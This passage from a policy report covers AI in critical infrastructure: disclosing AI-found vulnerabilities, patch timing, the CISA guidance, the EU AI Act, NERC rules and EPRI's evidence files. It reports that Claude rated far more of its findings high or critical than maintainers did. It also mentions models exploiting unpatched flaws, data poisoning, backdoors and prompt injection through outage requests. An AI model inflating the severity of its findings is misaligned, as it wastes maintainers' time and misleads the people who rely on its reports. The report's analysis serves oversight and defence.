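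Checking reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but reviewers and maintainers may judge the same finding differently. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By 6 November he had analysed 34 of them, finding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities. In September, among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A small waterworks that received such reports directly could waste weeks checking harmless findings.

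Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust results whose details it withholds. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them while the flaws are unrepaired, and its ledger partly answers the criticism. For findings it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash first and the details later, so anyone can check that it has not rewritten the finding in between. But the ledger covers only about a fifth of the candidate flaws, and Garrity noted in September that Anthropic updated it in occasional batches. Outsiders also cannot use the hash to judge a finding before the details are published.

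Infrastructure suppliers joined late. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that OT companies complained about being excluded from the first round. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June, including power and water organisations, and promised to shift support towards repairing flaws and installing the fixes. Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) reports that the company also started an OT security programme with 11 firms in October. Dragos notes that most AI-assisted searching for flaws has so far been on ordinary IT systems, so the experience of browser developers may not carry over to a plant.

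AI tools also make delay more dangerous. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can develop working attacks from flaws that are known but not yet widely patched, and can find ways to exploit software without its source code. Keeping source code secret therefore gives less protection than it once did, and attackers can study a published patch to work out what flaw it repairs. Plants that wait for an annual outage to install the patch will run the vulnerable version until then.

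In Anderson's terms, a tool that makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive changes nothing in the long run, provided defenders repair whatever they find. If defenders can complete only twice as many repairs, the rate in his example rises to roughly 10 × 10/2,000 = 0.05, five times the original. Glasswing suggests that repair is already slower than discovery for ordinary software, where a fix may be a few lines of code. With language models, a fix also may not last.

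### Measuring the race

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw differ widely. Red Sky Alliance's *Poor Cyber Hygiene Can Hurt Your Credit Rating* quotes the rating agency Moody's, which put the average time from public disclosure to first exploitation at 44 days in 2025. The companies Moody's rates took a median of 59 days to repair their most urgent flaws. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites a Google figure of minus seven days for the same year, meaning that attackers struck, on average, a week before a patch or announcement. The Moody's and Google exploitation figures probably cover different flaws and count from different events. If an attack comes before the patch, even installing the patch immediately is too late, and the plant has to rely on its fallback.

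Suppose a vendor repairs a model 14 days after hearing of a flaw, re-approval takes 28 days, and the plant waits another 182 days for an outage to install the repair, which is then running on day 224. If the finder publishes on day 59, 45 days after the repair became available, and attackers act at once, the plant is exposed for 165 days. If nobody publishes and attackers find the flaw on their own on day 100, it is exposed for 124 days. Publication therefore adds 41 days of exposure, but it would still be worthwhile if the deadline made the vendor and the plant finish more than 41 days sooner than they otherwise would. If attackers could find the flaw unaided by day 59, publication would add no exposure. An operator who heard privately on the first day and could switch to a safe fallback would not be exposed whether or not the finder published.

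Four measurements would replace the invented numbers in this example:

- How long vendors take to repair models, and how many repairs survive informed attacks and a further round of training.
- How long each plant takes to approve and install a repaired model. The slowest plants matter more than the median, because if half of 1,000 plants finish within 43 days, attackers still have 500 targets.
- How long operators need to switch to a fallback, which they can measure in drills, and how long the plant can run on it.
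- How soon attackers would find an undisclosed flaw. Independent discoveries give a clue. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

Regulators could collect the second and third without asking any vendor for its weights. They should record control systems separately from office software, and model repairs separately from code patches. If nearly every plant had a lasting repair or a working fallback before publication, publishing flaws would add little risk. If installation took a year and attackers rarely found the flaws unaided within that year, operators should be told privately and the public much later. If attackers needed only weeks even without disclosure, secrecy would delay attacks only briefly, so operators would have to limit what the model can do before anyone finds the next flaw.

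## What infrastructure operators are told, and what the rules require

An operator needs to know that a model is faulty in order to switch it off or limit what it controls. If nobody tells the operator, it still bears much of the cost of a failure. According to a Mondaq (2026) legal guide for American power generators, people harmed by an AI failure may sue the generator for negligence if it tested or supervised the system inadequately. They may also have a claim against the vendor for a defective algorithm, but courts could struggle to decide who is responsible for an opaque model's mistake. Standard insurance policies may exclude AI-related losses. The operator may therefore have to show that it properly tested a system whose weights and test records belong to another company.

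### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice for operators is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The partners come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They tell operators to demand the following from vendors of operational technology:

- A contract that sets out the product's AI features in detail, and a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside the product. The vendor should also say where it hosts its models.
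- A warning whenever the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- A policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including whether it may train models on them.
- An answer on whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or without a continuous connection to the vendor.
- Conditions under which the operator can switch AI features on and off.

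The warning is probably the most valuable of these. Vendors of ordinary software already tell customers about security flaws, but a model can give dangerous advice without a flaw in its code or an attacker. A vendor that learned its pump monitor fails in freezing weather would have to report this, even if the code had no bug.

The agencies want testing to become gradually more realistic. Operators start on equipment built for testing, move to non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then test in the live plant. An engineer could first replay old readings to a pump monitor, then connect it to a spare controller, and finally let it take readings from the real pump without controlling it. Operators who cannot do the early tests themselves can ask how the vendor tested the product and which software versions the results depend on.

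The agencies also tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the monitor checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal readings. It would raise about 88 false alarms a year, though a vendor could truthfully describe it as 99 per cent accurate on normal readings. If the pump develops two real faults a year and the monitor catches both, only about one alarm in 45 is genuine.

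The guidance's worked example is weaker on this point. In it, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and 10 per cent higher equipment effectiveness, but requires only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". The example lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. An operator who copied it would have no figure for how many failures the system may miss, although a missed failure could do far more damage than an unnecessary replacement.

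As a fail-safe, operators should keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They should also add AI failures to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the system. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of staff and other machines. The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved.

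They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because these models can invent plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision, so it is unclear whether this warning applies to advisory tools such as California's outage assistant.

The document creates no legal duty for operators or vendors, and a vendor can refuse every item on the list. A large utility can choose another vendor, but a small waterworks may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The agencies note that existing international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, so an operator cannot simply ask for a certificate instead.

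### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, and its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, these include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it a deployer. For infrastructure, these are usually the vendor and the utility.

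The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The vendor determines the intended purpose. A system used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

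The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of where the line falls.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning of likely outages; detecting anomalies for a human operator to check |
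| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic without changing any signals |

Most forecasting and maintenance tools are in the right-hand column of the table. The Commission even excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, although it accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability. The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart because both examine grid data and help a person decide. A vendor could probably move such a product from one column to the other by describing its purpose differently.

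By the same reasoning, the rules would not cover a pump monitor that only recommends maintenance, but they would probably cover one that shuts the pump down to prevent a burst main. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. The Commission's draft guidelines, issued on 19 May 2026, are not binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark.

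### What vendors must disclose in Europe

The Act requires different documents for different readers. The most complete is the technical documentation, which covers how the vendor built and tested the system. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), vendors write it for national authorities and certification bodies, and smaller companies may use a simplified form. The authorities can also demand the training and test data and, if everything else proves insufficient, the source code, but operators have no general right to any of this material.

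Operators receive the instructions for use instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* reproduces the main requirement that a system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the vendor tested it for, and the known circumstances that could reduce them. They must also explain how people can oversee the system and, where relevant, how to keep its logs. This gives an operator much of the information it needs to set limits and prepare a fallback, but not enough to repeat the vendor's tests, let alone prove anything about the network.

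Another article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Vendors must address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, and the article lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. It sets no numerical limit on disturbances and does not specify how skilled the attackers in a test must be. A vendor with a formal proof and a vendor with a list of old attacks that failed could therefore both claim to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, a product can also satisfy the cybersecurity part by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, so the vendor does not have to demonstrate the same thing twice.

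Nobody outside the company has to confirm these claims before an infrastructure system goes on sale. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, outside certification of systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses currently applies only to biometric ones, such as face recognition. Vendors of infrastructure systems assess their own systems. The authorities can examine a system in depth but might never do so, and the utility has to rely on what the vendor wrote.

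The amendments do more for companies further up the supply chain. If a vendor builds a high-risk product around another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

A utility can acquire similar rights if it becomes a provider itself, for example by turning a maintenance model into one that shuts pumps down. The original vendor must then supply sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so vendors have a reason to include that restriction in every manual. A utility that ignored the restriction would take on all of a provider's duties without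 the information needed to fulfil them.

### Registration and the delay to 2027

Most vendors of high-risk systems on the Act's list must register their products in an EU database, much of which is public. The European Commission's *Article 49*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, confirms that vendors of infrastructure systems register them at national level instead. The article does not say who may consult the national registers.

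This arrangement keeps attackers from looking up which AI product protects which kind of plant. It also prevents a utility from using the EU database to find out what other suppliers offer or which products its neighbours might be running. As worded, the exception does not cover infrastructure systems that are on the list but that the vendor concludes pose no significant risk and are therefore not high-risk. The vendor must register these in the EU database, so a less dangerous system could end up in a more public register than a high-risk one.

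The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate.

Many products will stay exempt for much longer, because the rules cover a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that lawfully sells a single pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may help some municipal waterworks.

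The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep old designs. Suppose a controller from 2027 is found to be easy to fool, and the best repair is a different kind of network. If the authorities regarded that as a significant change, the vendor would have to bring the whole product up to the new standard. It might instead add a small filter that an informed attacker could get past. Regulators could reduce this incentive by stating early which security repairs count as significant.

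### Grid rules in the United States

American electricity companies must follow the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces. Mondaq describes how the critical infrastructure protection standards apply to AI. An AI tool that connects to important control systems must satisfy three of them. One requires a secured boundary around the systems, another covers the security of the systems themselves, and a third requires companies to control changes to the systems' configuration.

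These rules govern who can access a system and who may change it. They help protect against someone swapping a model file or falsifying readings from inside the network. They were not designed to check whether a model gives the right answer, so a company could comply with all of them while running a detector that misses most attacks. The rule on changes suits AI best, but it is also the hardest to follow when the vendor updates the model every week.

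It is unsettled whether FERC would treat a violation caused by an AI system's decision like one caused by a person's. Companies face penalties even for unintentional violations, and the size of a penalty depends partly on whether the company reported the problem and had a compliance programme. A company that knows little about its vendor's model will find it harder to report problems properly or run a good compliance programme. The standards protect the main power system and do not cover waterworks.

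Secrecy rules also limit what the public can learn about the grid. A 2015 federal law lets FERC and the Department of Energy designate information about vital parts of the grid as critical electric infrastructure information once a federal agency holds it. Federal, state and local bodies may not release designated information in response to public-records requests. The experiments on grid detectors give some support for keeping a grid's physical details secret, but secrecy may also prevent outside researchers from seeing the data they would need to test an AI controller realistically.

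The law restricts what governments release to the public, but it gives a vendor no reason to withhold a model's failure conditions from the utility that bought it. The utility also has to share information with the vendor, which can hardly test its model for a plant without the plant's records. Mondaq warns that a generating company may lose trade-secret protection for such records if it shares them without a confidentiality agreement and limits on their use.

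State regulators had done little by late 2026. As of August, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. Its commission asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar inquiry in October. Both inquiries could show where utilities use AI, but not necessarily how well the utilities understand the models.

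A 2023 executive order told federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order called for a clearinghouse where operators could learn about AI-related cyber threats. If the clearinghouse works, it could warn operators about a dangerous model before the flaw becomes public, but it would depend on vendors reporting what they know.

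### The industry's evidence packages

Utilities are also trying to agree on what to ask. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, leads a project called SAFERai.power. T&D World reports that the project's founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA.

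EPRI's *SAFERai.power* centres on the AI System Risk File, a minimum set of evidence for each important use of AI. The file records what the system is for, where its data came from, what it can and cannot do, how people oversee it and how it performed in tests. It also covers the conditions of use, monitoring, past incidents and the events that should prompt a new assessment.

EPRI divides the evidence between vendor and utility, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular plant.

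| Vendor's evidence | Utility's evidence |
|---|---|
| Product version and intended purpose | Local settings and permissions |
| Limitations | Connections to other systems |
| Validation results | Staff training and procedures |
| Promised support | Oversight, monitoring and response to incidents |

The project also calls for stronger safeguards as a system gains autonomy. The levels range from tools that only advise, through supervised action and guarded autonomy, to full autonomy in exceptional cases. The safeguards depend on the consequences of an error and whether the system can issue commands, not only on the kind of model. This approach is close to the position of those who would limit unverified systems.

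The files are not finished yet. EPRI plans to publish a first version of the framework 13 to 18 months into the project and the complete open-source toolkit in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year for two years and contribute about 80 hours of experts' time. All members have the same access to the work regardless of how much they pay, and EPRI intends the tools to suit utilities without large AI teams. The tools are being written for electricity, but a small waterworks could adapt them.

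A standard file would let utilities compare products and notice what a vendor has left out. But EPRI's description does not require anyone independent to check what the vendor enters. The members could fix this by asking who ran each test, what access the testers had, and whether they knew about the system's defences.

EPRI has also begun testing models itself. EPRI Journal describes a benchmark that measures how accurately language models answer power-system questions written and reviewed by specialists. The results do not depend on vendors' claims, and one organisation can produce them for the whole industry. But they measure knowledge under normal conditions, so they would not show whether an instruction hidden in an outage request could mislead the model.

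### What operators still do not learn

The table compares the main needs of verification with the guidance and the law. Once in effect, the rules in the last column will apply only to high-risk systems.

| Information | Joint guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the product contains | Operators should ask | Goes to authorities |
| Known failure conditions | Operators should ask, and vendors should report new ones | Goes to operators |
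| Test results | Operators should test, or ask how the vendor did | Summary to operators, full reports to authorities |
| What the attackers in those tests knew | Not mentioned | Not expressly required |
| Weights, for proofs and backdoor scans | Not mentioned | No general right for operators |
| Evidence that the installed model is the tested one | Operators should watch for changes | Not expressly required |

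The missing weights are the least serious omission, because an auditor can examine them in confidence and report the result. Leaving out what the attackers in a test knew is more serious, because a robustness score without these details can badly mislead a buyer. The vendor could supply this information in one sentence. Evidence about the installed version can also be easy to provide. For a model that runs on site, the vendor can publish a hash of the tested file and the utility can compare it with the hash of its own copy.

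Better information might still change little. An operator with a good fallback may cope without it, and busy staff may never read a longer manual. Regulators could test this with three kinds of data.

The simplest approach is a survey that asks vendors and operators separately which model is in the product, when it fails, who last tested it, and on which version. Where their answers differ, information has been lost between them. Arizona's commission could add such questions to its inquiry. A random sample of 100 utilities would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that know when their models fail. Surveying only operators would be less useful, because they can't report dangers they don't know about.

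Incident records would show how long information takes to reach operators. For every failure or near miss, the vendor would report when it first saw signs of the problem, and the operator would report when it learned of them and when it acted. New disclosure rules would be worth enforcing if vendors had known for months before operators heard, but they would not help much if operators usually heard within a day and then took months to respond.

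An exercise in simulated control rooms could measure the benefit directly. Organisers would give half the crews the vendor's normal manual and the other half a short file with failure conditions, informed test results and instructions for the fallback. Every crew would face the same mix of ordinary faults and attacks. If the file raised the share of crews that switched to the fallback in time from 50 to 80 per cent, about 39 crews in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The organisers should also count unnecessary switches, since a crew that distrusts every alarm would score well on attacks but interrupt the supply for no reason.
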